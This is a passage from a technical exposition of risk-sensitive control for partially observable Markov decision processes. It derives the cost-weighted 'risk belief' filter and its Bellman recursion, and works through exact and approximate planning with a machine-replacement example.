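| Two moves: risk belief, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.954 |

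An agent now in cell 4 has been there from the start, so its accumulated cost is 2. The last entry of the risk belief is therefore $0.27\times e^2\approx1.995$, where 0.27 is the probability of starting in cell 4 and staying there through both moves. The entries for cells 1 and 2 have no exponential factor because every path to them that fits the observations has zero cost.

If the cost of a step is random even when the state and action are known, and the agent does not see it, the update must use the mean of the exponential, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma c}\mid s,a,s']$. Using the exponential of the mean cost would understate the risk. If the agent does see the cost, only states with the same $c(s,a)$ remain in the inner sum. The exponential then factors out, and $\sigma_t$ stays proportional to the ordinary belief, which is the exception noted at the end of the previous section.

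### The recursion and its proof

A policy assigns an action to each history, so once the policy is fixed, the observations determine the actions. Every term of $\sigma_N(s)$ is then the probability of one complete path and observation sequence times $e^{\gamma C}$ for that path. Adding over final states and observation sequences gives the whole objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma C}\big]=\sum_{o_1,\dots,o_N}\;\sum_s\sigma_N(s).$$

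A final cost $\Phi(s_N)$ would only put a factor $e^{\gamma\Phi(s)}$ next to $\sigma_N(s)$.

The hidden state no longer appears in the problem as something the agent has to guess. The agent steers a vector that it can compute exactly, and it wants the entries of the final vector to be small in total. Let $J_t(\sigma)$ now stand for the smallest total it can achieve from risk belief $\sigma$ at step $t$. The Bellman equation is

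$$J_t(\sigma)=\min_a\sum_o J_{t+1}\big(U_{a,o}\,\sigma\big),\qquad J_N(\sigma)=\sum_s\sigma(s).$$

Unlike the recursion for expected cost, this one has no separate term for the current cost and no observation probabilities, because $U_{a,o}$ already includes both.

An agent can act optimally on $\sigma$ alone. Backward induction shows that, from any history with risk belief $\sigma$ at step $t$, no policy can bring the sum of the final entries over all continuations below $J_t(\sigma)$, and that always picking a minimising action in the recursion achieves this value.

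At step $N$ there is nothing left to decide, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds at step $t+1$, and let some policy, which may use the entire history, choose action $a$ at step $t$. Observation $o$ then leads to a history with risk belief $U_{a,o}\sigma$. By assumption the continuations from that history contribute at least $J_{t+1}(U_{a,o}\sigma)$. Adding over observations,

$$\text{total}\;\ge\;\sum_o J_{t+1}\big(U_{a,o}\,\sigma\big)\;\ge\;J_t(\sigma).$$

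The second inequality holds because $J_t(\sigma)$ is the minimum over actions. Both become equalities if the agent picks a minimising action now and at every later step. This proves the claim, and at $t=0$ it gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma C}]\ge J_0(b_0)$ for every policy, with equality for a policy that depends only on the step number and the risk belief. Randomising does not help, since an average of totals cannot be lower than the lowest total. The risk belief is therefore a sufficient statistic for exponential utility.

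For a risk-seeking agent, with $\gamma<0$, the minimum becomes a maximum. Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus avoid the switch by multiplying the objective by the sign of $\gamma$, so the agent minimises in both cases.

The recursion runs over all non-negative vectors. An agent that starts from a known $b_0$ can reach only finitely many of them, but each step can multiply their number by the number of action–observation pairs. Exact planning therefore relies on $J_t$ being piecewise linear in $\sigma$.

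### The two histories again

In the two-history example, with $\gamma=1$, the risk belief after the free first action is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, the same as the ordinary belief. After the action that costs 2 in the bad state it is

$$\big(0.5,\;0.5\,e^2\big)\approx(0.5,\;3.69),$$

or $(0.12,\,0.88)$ when rescaled to sum to one. The ordinary belief is still $(0.5,\,0.5)$.

Only one decision remains, so the recursion needs a single step. It gives $e\,(0.5+3.69)\approx11.40$ for the safe action and $0.5+3.69\,e^{1.4}\approx15.48$ for the gamble, matching the direct calculation, so the agent chooses the safe action. From $(0.5,\,0.5)$ the agent gambles, as before.

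If a fair coin chooses the first action, each result of the coin is an observation with probability 1/2, and each risk belief is halved, to $(0.25,\,0.25)$ or $(0.25,\,1.85)$. The best values from these vectors are 1.26 and 5.70, which add up to 6.96, the expected exponential of an agent that remembers the coin's result. The agent needs no separate record of the result because the risk belief already reflects it.

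### A weighting, not an opinion

After the costly action, the agent should still estimate the probability of the bad state as 0.5. The 0.88 in its rescaled risk belief is a weight, not an estimate. It is larger because the agent has already lost 2 if the state is bad, so a further loss there reduces its utility more than the same loss in the good state.

The risk belief can be read as an insurance price. Suppose the agent faces no further costs and can buy a very small amount of insurance that pays out if the state is bad. A risk-neutral agent would pay up to 0.50 per unit of cover. The risk-sensitive agent breaks even at the premium $p$ per unit that satisfies $0.5\,p=0.5\,e^2(1-p)$, so it would pay up to 0.88.

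The risk belief alone does not determine the ordinary belief. The pair $(0.12,\,0.88)$ could come from even odds and a past loss of 2 in the bad state, or from no past loss and evidence that the state is probably bad. The optimal action is the same in both cases. An agent that has to report probabilities, or raise an alarm when a fault is likely, must also run the ordinary filter.

*Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* (James, 2003) describes the quantum counterpart of the risk belief as knowledge "tempered by" purpose. The physical model in that paper uses the true conditional state, while the controller runs a modified filter that includes the cost function. A simulation of a risk-sensitive POMDP likewise generates the next observation from the true probabilities and chooses the next action using the risk belief.

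With expected cost, an engineer can build the filter before choosing a cost function, but with exponential utility, changing the costs or $\gamma$ also changes the filter. James (2012) concludes in *Information States in Control Theory* that estimation is no longer separated from control. Control theorists still call a policy "separated" if it depends on the history only through the information state, and the optimal risk-sensitive policy is separated in that sense.

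### The derivation through a reference measure

The risk belief was first derived by a different argument. *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (James, Baras and Elliott, 1994) treats systems with continuous states and observations, both subject to Gaussian noise. It replaces the true probability law with a reference measure, an artificial law under which the observations are pure noise, and corrects for the replacement with a weight. *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines* (Baras and James, 1997) carries out the same steps for finite models, where they are easier to follow.

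Let $n$ be the number of possible observations. Under the reference measure $P^\dagger$, each observation has probability $1/n$ at every step, whatever the hidden state and whatever came before. The hidden state still moves according to $T$ under the agent's actions. The likelihood ratio compares the true probability of the observations with the artificial one:

$$\Lambda_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{O(s_k,a_{k-1},o_k)}{1/n}=n^t\prod_{k=1}^{t}O(s_k,a_{k-1},o_k).$$

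For any quantity $X$ that the episode determines, $\mathbb{E}[X]=\mathbb{E}^\dagger[\Lambda_N X]$. For example, if a two-valued sensor is right 80% of the time, each correct reading contributes a factor of 1.6 to $\Lambda_N$ and each wrong one a factor of 0.4. Correct and wrong readings are equally likely under the reference measure, so the factor averages 1, as it must.

The objective is then $\mathbb{E}^\dagger[\Lambda_N e^{\gamma C}]$. Conditioning on the observations suggests the vector

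$$\sigma^\dagger_t(s)=\mathbb{E}^\dagger\big[\mathbf 1\{s_t=s\}\,\Lambda_t\,e^{\gamma K_t}\,\big|\,o_1,\dots,o_t\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{s_t=s\}$ is 1 if the present state is $s$ and 0 otherwise. The conditioning is harmless. The observations fix the agent's actions, but under $P^\dagger$ they carry no further information about the states. The expectation is therefore a plain sum over paths, with weight $b_0(s_0)\prod_k T(s_k,a_k,s_{k+1})$ for each path. Writing out $\Lambda_t$ and $K_t$ recovers the earlier definition, apart from the powers of $n$:

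$$\sigma^\dagger_t(s)=n^t\,\sigma_t(s).$$

The Bellman equation in this version averages over uniformly distributed observations. If $S_t$ is the value function, then

$$S_t(\sigma)=\min_a\frac1n\sum_o S_{t+1}\big(n\,U_{a,o}\,\sigma\big),\qquad S_N(\sigma)=\sum_s\sigma(s).$$

Multiplying $\sigma$ by a positive number multiplies $S_N(\sigma)$ by the same number, and by induction the same is true of every $S_t$. The $n$ inside therefore cancels the $1/n$ outside, and $S_t=J_t$.

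Papers differ in which state an observation depends on. Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus use the form given here, where it depends on the state after the move. James, Baras and Elliott let it depend on the state before the move, so their likelihood ratio uses the previous state where $\Lambda_t$ above uses the new one, and the observation probability moves inside the sum over $s$ in the update.

For a finite model the change of measure is a detour, since the sum over paths gives the result directly. With continuous observations it is more useful. Suppose the sensor reads $y=h(x)+v$, where $x$ is the hidden state and $v$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\varepsilon$, and let the reference measure make $y$ itself Gaussian noise with the same variance. Each step then contributes the factor

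$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{h(x)\,y-\tfrac12h(x)^2}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

to the likelihood ratio. The distribution of the next reading does not depend on the action or on $\sigma$, which keeps the Bellman equation simple. The risk belief is now a function on the whole state space instead of a short list of numbers. James and colleagues accordingly warn that both the forward recursion for $\sigma$ and the backward recursion for the value are infinite-dimensional, and that applications will usually need approximations.

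The method also extends to continuous time, where the filtering equation for $\sigma$ has an extra term that makes the weight on each state grow at a rate of $\gamma$ times the running cost in that state. James and colleagues let the noise shrink to zero in the same set-up, and this limit connects risk-sensitive control with worst-case control.

### The derivation without one

Bäuerle and Rieder reach the same vector without changing the probability law. They begin with the joint distribution $\mu_t(s,k)$ of the hidden state and the total cost so far, given the history. This is an ordinary posterior on a larger state space, and Bayes' rule updates it. For a finite POMDP without discounting, the update is

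$$\mu_{t+1}(s',k')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_sT(s,a,s')\,\mu_t\big(s,\,k'-c(s,a)\big)}{P(o\mid b_t,a)}.$$

The agent could act optimally using $\mu_t$, but $\mu_t$ can be large. After ten steps that each cost 0 or 1, the total cost has eleven possible values for each hidden state.

Exponential utility lets the agent compress this distribution. Multiply both sides by $e^{\gamma k'}$ and sum over $k'$. Because $e^{\gamma(k+c)}=e^{\gamma k}e^{\gamma c}$, the vector $w_t(s)=\sum_k e^{\gamma k}\mu_t(s,k)$ obeys its own recursion:

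$$w_{t+1}(s')=\frac{1}{P(o\mid b_t,a)}\;O(s',a,o)\sum_sT(s,a,s')\,e^{\gamma c(s,a)}\,w_t(s).$$

The agent no longer needs the separate cost levels. If it could have reached the bad state at either low or high cost, $\mu_t$ records the two cases separately, while $w_t$ adds their weights. Apart from the factor in front, which is the same for every $s'$, this is the update $U_{a,o}$.

By definition $w_t(s)=b_t(s)\,m_t(s)$. The direct sum over paths gave $\ell_t\,b_t(s)\,m_t(s)$, and the reference measure gave $n^t\,\ell_t\,b_t(s)\,m_t(s)$. The three vectors differ only by factors that do not depend on the hidden state, so they point in the same direction. In the corridor, which has two possible observations, the direct sum after two moves is $(0.037,\,0.060,\,0,\,1.995)$, and the reference measure gives $n^t=2^2=4$ times as much. Bäuerle and Rieder divide $w_t$ by its sum, which gives $(0.018,\,0.029,\,0,\,0.954)$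 here, and they identify the result with the normalised information state of the earlier literature.

They regard their route as the simpler one. It also explains the risk belief as an exponential average over a genuine posterior distribution, and it starts from an object that works for other utility functions, for which the compression usually fails. But they assume that costs are bounded and that the transition density is bounded and continuous, conditions that any finite model meets. James and colleagues make similar assumptions, which they describe as stronger than necessary.

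### Normalising the risk belief

Multiplying $\sigma$ by a positive constant does not change the best action, because $J_t(\lambda\sigma)=\lambda J_t(\sigma)$ for every $\lambda>0$ and the value of every action scales by the same factor. Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus state as a lemma that an optimal policy is constant along rays from the origin. In practice the agent should rescale $\sigma$ at every step, because without normalisation it is a product of many observation probabilities and exponentials and soon becomes too small or too large for a computer to store.

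Let $\theta$ be a risk belief that sums to one. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the unnormalised update has the total

$$z(\theta,a,o)=\sum_{s'}(U_{a,o}\,\theta)(s'),$$

and dividing by it gives the next normalised vector, $\theta^{a,o}=U_{a,o}\theta/z(\theta,a,o)$. In these terms the Bellman equation is

$$J_t(\theta)=\min_a\sum_o z(\theta,a,o)\,J_{t+1}\big(\theta^{a,o}\big),\qquad J_N(\theta)=1.$$

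This is Bäuerle and Rieder's theorem for exponential utility, written for a finite model without discounting. (They divide the utility by $\gamma$, so their recursion starts from $1/\gamma$ and keeps the minimum for both signs of $\gamma$.) It resembles the recursion for expected cost, with $z$ in the place of the observation probabilities. But $z$ is not a probability. Adding over observations gives

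$$\sum_o z(\theta,a,o)=\sum_s\theta(s)\,e^{\gamma c(s,a)},$$

which exceeds 1 whenever $\gamma$ and the costs are positive.

Suppose the costly first action in the two-history example also reveals the state. Then $z$ is 0.5 for the good state and 3.69 for the bad one, a total of 4.19. The agent then gambles in the good state, with value 1, and plays safe in the bad one, with value $e$. The recursion gives $0.5\times1+3.69\times e\approx10.54$, which is the correct expected exponential. Using the true observation probabilities, 0.5 each, would give 1.86, because they leave out the cost of the first action.

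The agent can therefore discard the scale accumulated from past steps, but it must keep the scale that its next action adds. Rescaling $z$ to sum to one would remove the immediate cost from the comparison between actions, so at the last step every action would have the value 1, whatever its cost.

Taking logarithms puts the immediate cost in plain view. Let $\hat p(o\mid\theta,a)$ be $z(\theta,a,o)$ divided by its total over observations, and let $R_t=\frac1\gamma\ln J_t$. Then $R_N=0$ and

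$$R_t(\theta)=\min_a\Big\{\frac1\gamma\ln\sum_s\theta(s)\,e^{\gamma c(s,a)}+\frac1\gamma\ln\sum_o\hat p(o\mid\theta,a)\,e^{\gamma R_{t+1}(\theta^{a,o})}\Big\}.$$

The first term is the entropic risk of the immediate cost, and the second is the entropic risk of what follows. The similar formula in the previous section used the ordinary belief and failed over several steps. This one works because both terms use weights that include the costs already incurred.

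The hidden cost of plus or minus 1, incurred ten times, shows the difference. If the sign stays fixed, the risk belief shifts further towards the costly sign after every step. The first step contributes $\ln\cosh1\approx0.43$ to the entropic risk, the second $\ln\cosh2-\ln\cosh1\approx0.89$, the third about 0.98, and later ones almost 1 each. These contributions sum to $\ln\cosh10\approx9.31$, the true entropic risk of the total cost. If the sign is instead redrawn at random at each step, the normalised risk belief returns to $(0.5,\,0.5)$ each time. Every step then contributes 0.43, and the total of 4.34 is also correct.

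### The adjoint vector

The risk belief collects probability and cost from the start of the episode up to now. A companion vector does the same from the end of the episode backwards. Baras and James call it the adjoint process and define it, apart from the factors of $n$, by

$$\nu_N(s)=1,\qquad \nu_{t-1}=U_{a_{t-1},o_t}^{\top}\,\nu_t,$$

where $\top$ denotes the transpose. The entry $\nu_t(s)$ adds up all future paths from state $s$, each weighted by the exponential of its cost and by its joint probability with the observations that actually follow.

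The inner product of the two vectors is the same at every step:

$$\sum_s\sigma_t(s)\,\nu_t(s)=\sum_s(U\sigma_{t-1})(s)\,\nu_t(s)=\sum_s\sigma_{t-1}(s)\,(U^{\top}\nu_t)(s)=\sum_s\sigma_{t-1}(s)\,\nu_{t-1}(s),$$

with $U=U_{a_{t-1},o_t}$. At the last step it equals $\sum_s\sigma_N(s)$, the contribution of this observation sequence to the objective. For the two-history example, with the costly first action followed by the gamble, the vectors are as follows.

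| Step | Risk belief σ (good, bad) | Adjoint vector ν (good, bad) | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, before either action | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 29.96) | 15.48 |
| 1, after the costly action | (0.5, 3.69) | (1, 4.06) | 15.48 |
| 2, after the gamble | (0.5, 14.98) | (1, 1) | 15.48 |

As the episode goes on, the cost moves from the adjoint vector into the risk belief. The entry $\nu_t(s)$ is also the sensitivity of the final total to small changes in $\sigma_t(s)$, with the actions and observations held fixed.

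An agent cannot compute $\nu_t$ while acting, because $\nu_t$ depends on future observations. Summing $\nu_t(s)$ over all possible future observation sequences, with the actions that the policy would take, removes this dependence and gives $G_t(s)$, the expected exponential of the cost still to come. The sum $\sum_s\sigma_t(s)\,G_t(s)$ is then $\ell_t$ times the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma C}\mid h_t]$, the formula that the previous section started from. Zhang and colleagues average the adjoint vector in this way to obtain the beta vectors of their learning algorithm.

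Baras and James also use the adjoint vector in their optimality proof. They evaluate an arbitrary policy by the expected inner product from a given $\sigma$ onward, under the reference measure, and show by backward induction that it is never less than the value function. Each induction step uses the invariance of the inner product. Apart from the adjoint notation, this is the same induction as above.

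### The limit as γ goes to 0

When $\gamma$ tends to 0, the factor $e^{\gamma c(s,a)}$ tends to 1, so $U_{a,o}$ loses its cost term and the risk belief becomes $\ell_t\,b_t$, the ordinary belief before rescaling. The value function $J_t(\sigma)$ tends to $\sum_s\sigma(s)$ whatever the agent does, so the difference between good and bad policies appears in the next term of the expansion in $\gamma$.

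Write $J^0_t(b)$ for the smallest expected cost from step $t$ onward, the value function of the first section. Extend it to vectors that do not sum to one by letting it scale with the vector. The expansion is then

$$J_t(\sigma)=\sum_s\sigma(s)+\gamma\,J^0_t(\sigma)+o(\gamma),$$

where $o(\gamma)$ stands for terms that vanish faster than $\gamma$. It holds at $t=N$, where $J^0_N=0$. If it holds at $t+1$, substitute it into the Bellman equation. Summing the leading terms over observations gives $\sum_s e^{\gamma c(s,a)}\sigma(s)$, or $\sum_s\sigma(s)+\gamma\sum_s c(s,a)\,\sigma(s)$ to first order. The terms in $\gamma$ therefore add up to the immediate expected cost plus the expected future cost, and the minimum over actions is $J^0_t(\sigma)$.

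So, for a normalised vector, $\frac1\gamma\ln J_t(\theta)\to J^0_t(\theta)$. James and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for their continuous model and point out that it requires normalisation. Without normalisation, the logarithm contains an extra term, $\frac1\gamma\ln\sum_s\sigma(s)$, which need not converge. After two moves in the corridor, this term is already about $-99$ at $\gamma=0.01$.

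The two-history example shows how the decision itself changes with $\gamma$. The agent prefers the safe action when the normalised weight on the bad state exceeds

$$\frac{e^{\gamma}-1}{e^{1.4\gamma}-1}.$$

After the free first action this weight is always 0.5. After the costly one it is $e^{2\gamma}/(1+e^{2\gamma})$.

| γ | Weight on bad after the costly action | Weight above which safe is better | Choice after the free action | Choice after the costly action |
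|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | Gamble | Gamble |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | Gamble | Gamble |
| 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.66 | Gamble | Nearly indifferent |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.56 | Gamble | Safe |
| 1.41 | 0.94 | 0.50 | Nearly indifferent | Safe |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.41 | Safe | Safe |

Risk aversion both raises the weight on the state in which the agent has already lost money and lowers the weight at which the agent stops gambling. A planner that combined the ordinary belief with a risk-sensitive choice of the last action would account for only the second effect, and would still gamble after the costly history for $\gamma$ below about 1.41.

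## Exact planning and the machine-replacement problem

A planner that knows the model can solve the Bellman equation for the risk belief exactly, because the value function is the minimum of finitely many linear functions for any number of remaining steps. Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus proved this for exponential utility, and their proof also gives an algorithm. They then applied it to a machine-replacement problem small enough to solve by hand, in which the machine may have failed without the operator knowing.

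### Finitely many vectors

At the end of the episode, $J_N(\sigma)$ is the sum of the entries of $\sigma$, which is the inner product of $\sigma$ with the vector $(1,\dots,1)$. Let $\mathcal V_0$ be the set containing just that vector. Now suppose that with $k-1$ steps left there is a finite set $\mathcal V_{k-1}$ such that $J_{N-k+1}(\sigma)=\min_{\alpha\in\mathcal V_{k-1}}\alpha\cdot\sigma$. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives

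$$J_{N-k}(\sigma)=\min_a\sum_o\min_{\alpha\in\mathcal V_{k-1}}\alpha\cdot\big(U_{a,o}\,\sigma\big).$$

The inner minimum picks one vector $\alpha_o$ for each observation. Picking them one at a time gives the same result as picking the whole list at once, so the minimum can move outside the sum:

$$J_{N-k}(\sigma)=\min_a\,\min_{(\alpha_o)}\Big(\sum_o U_{a,o}^{\top}\alpha_o\Big)\cdot\sigma.$$

The bracket is a fixed vector that does not depend on $\sigma$. The set for $k$ steps is therefore

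$$\mathcal V_k=\Big\{\sum_o U_{a,o}^{\top}\alpha_o\;:\;a\in A,\ \alpha_o\in\mathcal V_{k-1}\Big\},$$

and $J_{N-k}$ is the minimum of $\alpha\cdot\sigma$ over this set. That makes it piecewise linear, and a minimum of linear functions is always concave.

Each vector belongs to a plan: take action $a$ now, then follow the plan behind $\alpha_o$ after observing $o$. Written out, its entries are

$$\alpha(s)=e^{\gamma c(s,a)}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_o O(s',a,o)\,\alpha_o(s'),$$

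the expected exponential of the remaining cost if the hidden state is $s$ and the agent follows the plan. To act, the agent computes $\alpha\cdot\sigma$ for every stored vector and takes the first action of the plan with the smallest value.

The construction for expected cost differs only in how the current cost enters. *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing* (2017) illustrates the similarity by extending the expected-cost value function to vectors that do not sum to one. It proves that the function scales with the vector and uses this property to show that the function is piecewise linear and concave.

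Because the value function is concave, free information cannot make the agent worse off. If $\sigma$ is the sum of two risk beliefs $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, then $J(\sigma)\ge J(\sigma_1)+J(\sigma_2)$. The right-hand side is the value for an agent that learns which of the two applies before it acts. For a risk-seeking agent, the value function is convex instead.

### Growth and pruning

Every vector in $\mathcal V_k$ comes from one action and one earlier vector per observation, so

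$$|\mathcal V_k|\le|A|\cdot|\mathcal V_{k-1}|^{|\Omega|}.$$

With two actions and two observations, the bound on the number of vectors is 1, 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 for zero to four steps, and it passes two billion at five. Risk aversion does not raise this bound, which is the same for expected cost. An agent that starts from one known belief could instead search forward through its possible histories. Four steps lead to $4^4=256$ final risk beliefs, far fewer than 32,768 vectors. The vector method becomes competitive once the planner discards most of its vectors.

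The simplest test drops a vector if some other vector is at least as small in every entry. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) describes this test for ordinary POMDPs, where a planner can apply it at any iteration. It is equally safe here because the entries of $\sigma$ and every $U_{a,o}$ are non-negative, so removing a dominated vector never changes the minimum, now or after further backward steps.

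Some useless vectors are beaten at every $\sigma$ but pass this test because no single competitor beats them everywhere. The planner finds them with a linear program that searches the normalised risk beliefs for one at which the candidate vector has a strictly smaller inner product than every competitor. If there is none, the planner drops the candidate. Checking normalised beliefs is enough because scaling $\sigma$ scales all the inner products equally. This test also takes a lot of computation, as *Computational Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (2014) points out for ordinary POMDPs.

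In *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Coraluppi and Marcus report an exact algorithm for exponential utility. It follows Smallwood and Sondik's method for expected cost but uses the normalised risk belief instead of the posterior.

### Approximate planners

Point-based value iteration, which Pineau, Gordon and Thrun describe in *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving*, limits the number of vectors in advance. The planner chooses a finite set of beliefs and at each backward step builds only the best vector for each one. For exponential utility, these would be normalised risk beliefs $\theta$. For each $\theta$, action and observation, the planner would find the stored vector that minimises $\alpha\cdot(U_{a,o}\theta)$, add up the results over observations, and keep the vector for the best action. Every stored vector still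 belongs to a plan the agent can carry out, so the computed value is never below the lowest achievable risk.

Planners of this kind usually collect beliefs that the agent might reach, and the reachable risk beliefs depend on the costs and on $\gamma$. In the corridor example, the risk belief soon puts much more weight on the costly cell than the ordinary belief does, so a set of points gathered with the ordinary filter would include few near the risk beliefs the agent reaches.

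Heuristic search value iteration keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value function and updates them at points where the gap between them is large. When the goal is to minimize cost, the stored vectors give the upper bound. The lower bound follows from concavity. If $\sigma$ is a weighted average of points with known values, the value at $\sigma$ is at least the same weighted average of those values. Both bounds remain valid for $J_t(\sigma)$.

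A grid over the normalised risk beliefs is also possible, but large $\gamma$ makes it coarse. Suppose costs per step vary over a range of width $w$, and $k$ steps remain. Applying the best plan for $\theta'$ at a neighbouring point $\theta$ shows that

$$\frac{J(\theta)}{J(\theta')}\le1+\tfrac12\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_1\,\big(e^{\gamma kw}-1\big),$$

where $\|\theta-\theta'\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between entries. Take ten steps, costs between 0 and 1, and two points that differ by a shift of 0.01 in weight from one state to another. At $\gamma=0.1$ the bound allows an error of 0.17 in entropic risk. At $\gamma=1$ it allows 5.4, when the total cost itself cannot exceed 10. The actual error may be much smaller, but a grid that is fine enough for a nearly risk-neutral agent may be useless for a cautious one.

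Few of these methods have been tried with exponential utility. Höft, Guo and colleagues (2019) used a grid with nearest-neighbour interpolation in *Risk Sensitivity under Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, but they applied it to ordinary beliefs. Bäuerle and Rieder describe only one of the earlier papers they review, on average cost in a finite model, as emphasising numerical aspects. Hou and colleagues built a search-based planner, but for their cost-threshold problem. Point-based value iteration and heuristic search do not appear to have been tested on the risk belief, although the mathematics would allow it.

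No exact method will be fast on every problem. Pineau and colleagues call exact solutions intractable for all but the smallest POMDPs, and Zhang and colleagues say the same of general POMDPs, whether the agent plans or learns. Exponential utility does not escape this. If the total cost can only be 0 or 1, then

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\gamma C}\big]=1+(e^{\gamma}-1)\,P(C=1),$$

so for every $\gamma>0$ the risk-averse agent and the risk-neutral one rank all policies alike. Deciding whether some policy makes such a cost 0 for certain is already PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The risk-sensitive problem contains this one as a special case.

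### A machine that may have failed

Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus solve a standard benchmark problem for maintenance in factories and communication systems. A unit is either working or failed, and the controller cannot see which. At each step the controller keeps or replaces the unit. Keeping costs nothing if the unit works and $c_f$ if it has failed. Replacing costs $c_r$ in either case, with $c_r>c_f>0$, and the next step starts with a working unit. A working unit that the controller keeps fails with probability $p$, and a failed unit stays failed until the controller replaces it. After each step a sensor signals "working" or "failed" and is right with probability $q$, between 1/2 and 1.

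Write $\sigma=(x,y)$ for the weights on working and failed, and let $q_o$ be the probability that a working unit produces signal $o$, so that $q_o$ is $q$ for "working" and $1-q$ for "failed". The update matrices are

$$U_{\text{keep},o}=\begin{pmatrix}(1-p)\,q_o&0\\ p\,(1-q_o)&(1-q_o)\,e^{\gamma c_f}\end{pmatrix},\qquad
U_{\text{replace},o}=\begin{pmatrix}q_o\,e^{\gamma c_r}&q_o\,e^{\gamma c_r}\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

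In the original paper each matrix carries an extra factor of 2, the number of signals, which comes from the reference measure.

Take $p=0.1$, $c_f=1$, $c_r=1.5$, $q=0.8$ and $\gamma=1$. The backward construction then gives these vectors.

| Steps left | Plan | Entry if working | Entry if failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | 1 | 2.72 | Stays |
| 1 | Replace | 4.48 | 4.48 | Dominated |
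| 2 | Keep, keep | 1.17 | 7.39 | Stays |
| 2 | Replace, keep | 4.48 | 4.48 | Stays |
| 3 | Keep throughout | 1.79 | 20.09 | Stays |
| 3 | Keep, then replace if the signal is "failed" | 2.16 | 13.76 | Stays |
| 3 | Keep, then replace if the signal is "working" | 4.12 | 18.50 | Dominated |
| 3 | Keep, then replace | 4.48 | 12.18 | Fails the linear program |
| 3 | Replace, then keep | 5.25 | 5.25 | Stays |

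The other three three-step plans that begin with a replacement each have the same entry for both states, always above 5.25, so they are also dominated. With pruning at every stage, the planner builds 8 vectors for three steps instead of 128, and keeps 3. For the fourth step, it would build $2\times3^2=18$ instead of 32,768.

With three steps left, if the normalised weight on failure is below 0.054, the controller keeps the unit now and at the next step, whatever the next signal. Between 0.054 and 0.267, it keeps the unit for now but replaces it if the next signal is "failed". Above 0.267, it replaces the unit at once. With two steps left, it replaces the unit if the weight is above 0.532.

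Suppose the unit has failed with probability 0.1 at the start, the controller keeps it, and the signal is "failed". The unnormalised risk belief becomes $(0.162,\,0.289)$, which puts a weight of 0.64 on failure. This exceeds the threshold of 0.532, so the controller replaces the unit. The ordinary posterior probability of failure is only 0.48, so a controller that compared it with the same threshold would keep the unit, and its expected exponential after this signal would be larger, in the ratio of 2.33 to 2.02. The gap between 0.48 and 0.64 comes from the cost of 1 that the controller has already incurred if the unit was failed from the start.

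### The threshold line

The rule has the same form at every stage. If replacing the unit is optimal for some risk beliefs, a line through the origin separates them from the beliefs for which keeping it is optimal. The replacement region is the side that contains certain failure.

Replacing costs $c_r$ in either state and leaves a unit that is known to work, so the value of replacing is a constant times $x+y$, which is linear in $\sigma$. The value of keeping is concave, so the set where it is at least as large as the value of replacing is convex. Because both values scale with $\sigma$, this set is a wedge with its tip at the origin. Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus prove convexity in this way for every resetting action, with any number of states.

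It remains to show that the wedge, if there is one, includes certain failure. Suppose keeping were optimal for a unit known to have failed. Signals about that unit give no new information, so the best plan can ignore them until it replaces the unit, if it ever does. Now apply the same plan to a unit that might be working. The plan costs no more before the replacement than it does for the failed unit, and the two cases are identical afterwards. Its total cost is therefore no higher than for the failed unit, for which it is at least as good as replacing immediately. Replacing has the same value in both states, so keeping would be optimal at every risk belief and there would be no wedge.

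The position of the line follows from the case in which the controller never replaces. Let $g_k$ be the expected exponential of the cost over $k$ steps of keeping a unit that works at the start. The first step is free, so $g_1=1$, and conditioning on whether the unit fails during that step gives

$$g_{k+1}=(1-p)\,g_k+p\,e^{\gamma kc_f}.$$

A failed unit costs $c_f$ at every step, so keeping throughout has the vector $(g_k,\,e^{\gamma kc_f})$. Replacing now and keeping the new unit has both entries equal to $e^{\gamma c_r}g_{k-1}$. Let $k$ be the smallest number of remaining steps at which replacing is ever worthwhile. There the controller replaces when

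$$\frac yx>\frac{e^{\gamma c_r}g_{k-1}-g_k}{e^{\gamma kc_f}-e^{\gamma c_r}g_{k-1}}.$$

In the example, $k=2$ and the right-hand side is $(4.48-1.17)/(7.39-4.48)\approx1.14$, which corresponds to the normalised weight of 0.532. The sensor's accuracy $q$ does not appear because neither plan depends on later signals. With more steps left, $q$ affects the threshold, and at every stage it affects how quickly the risk belief reaches the threshold.

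In *Analysis of a risk-sensitive control problem for hidden Markov chains*, Hernández-Hernández, Marcus and Fard (1999) again characterised the structure of the optimal risk-sensitive controllers for the replacement problem.

### When replacing never pays

If replacing is not worthwhile even for a unit that has certainly failed, the controller should never replace. With $K$ steps left, this requires $e^{\gamma Kc_f}\le e^{\gamma c_r}g_{K-1}$, or

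$$c_r\ \ge\ Kc_f-\frac{\ln g_{K-1}}{\gamma}.$$

Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus show that this condition is necessary and sufficient for keeping the machine throughout the last $K$ steps. For $K=3$, $c_f=1$ and $p=0.1$, the recursion gives $g_2=0.9+0.1e^{\gamma}$, which is 1.172 at $\gamma=1$ and 2.909 at $\gamma=3$. Subtracting $(\log g_2)/\gamma$ from 3 gives the critical price, the lowest at which the controller never replaces the machine. It is 2.84 at $\gamma=1$ and 2.64 at $\gamma=3$. The next table gives the critical price for this and other horizons.

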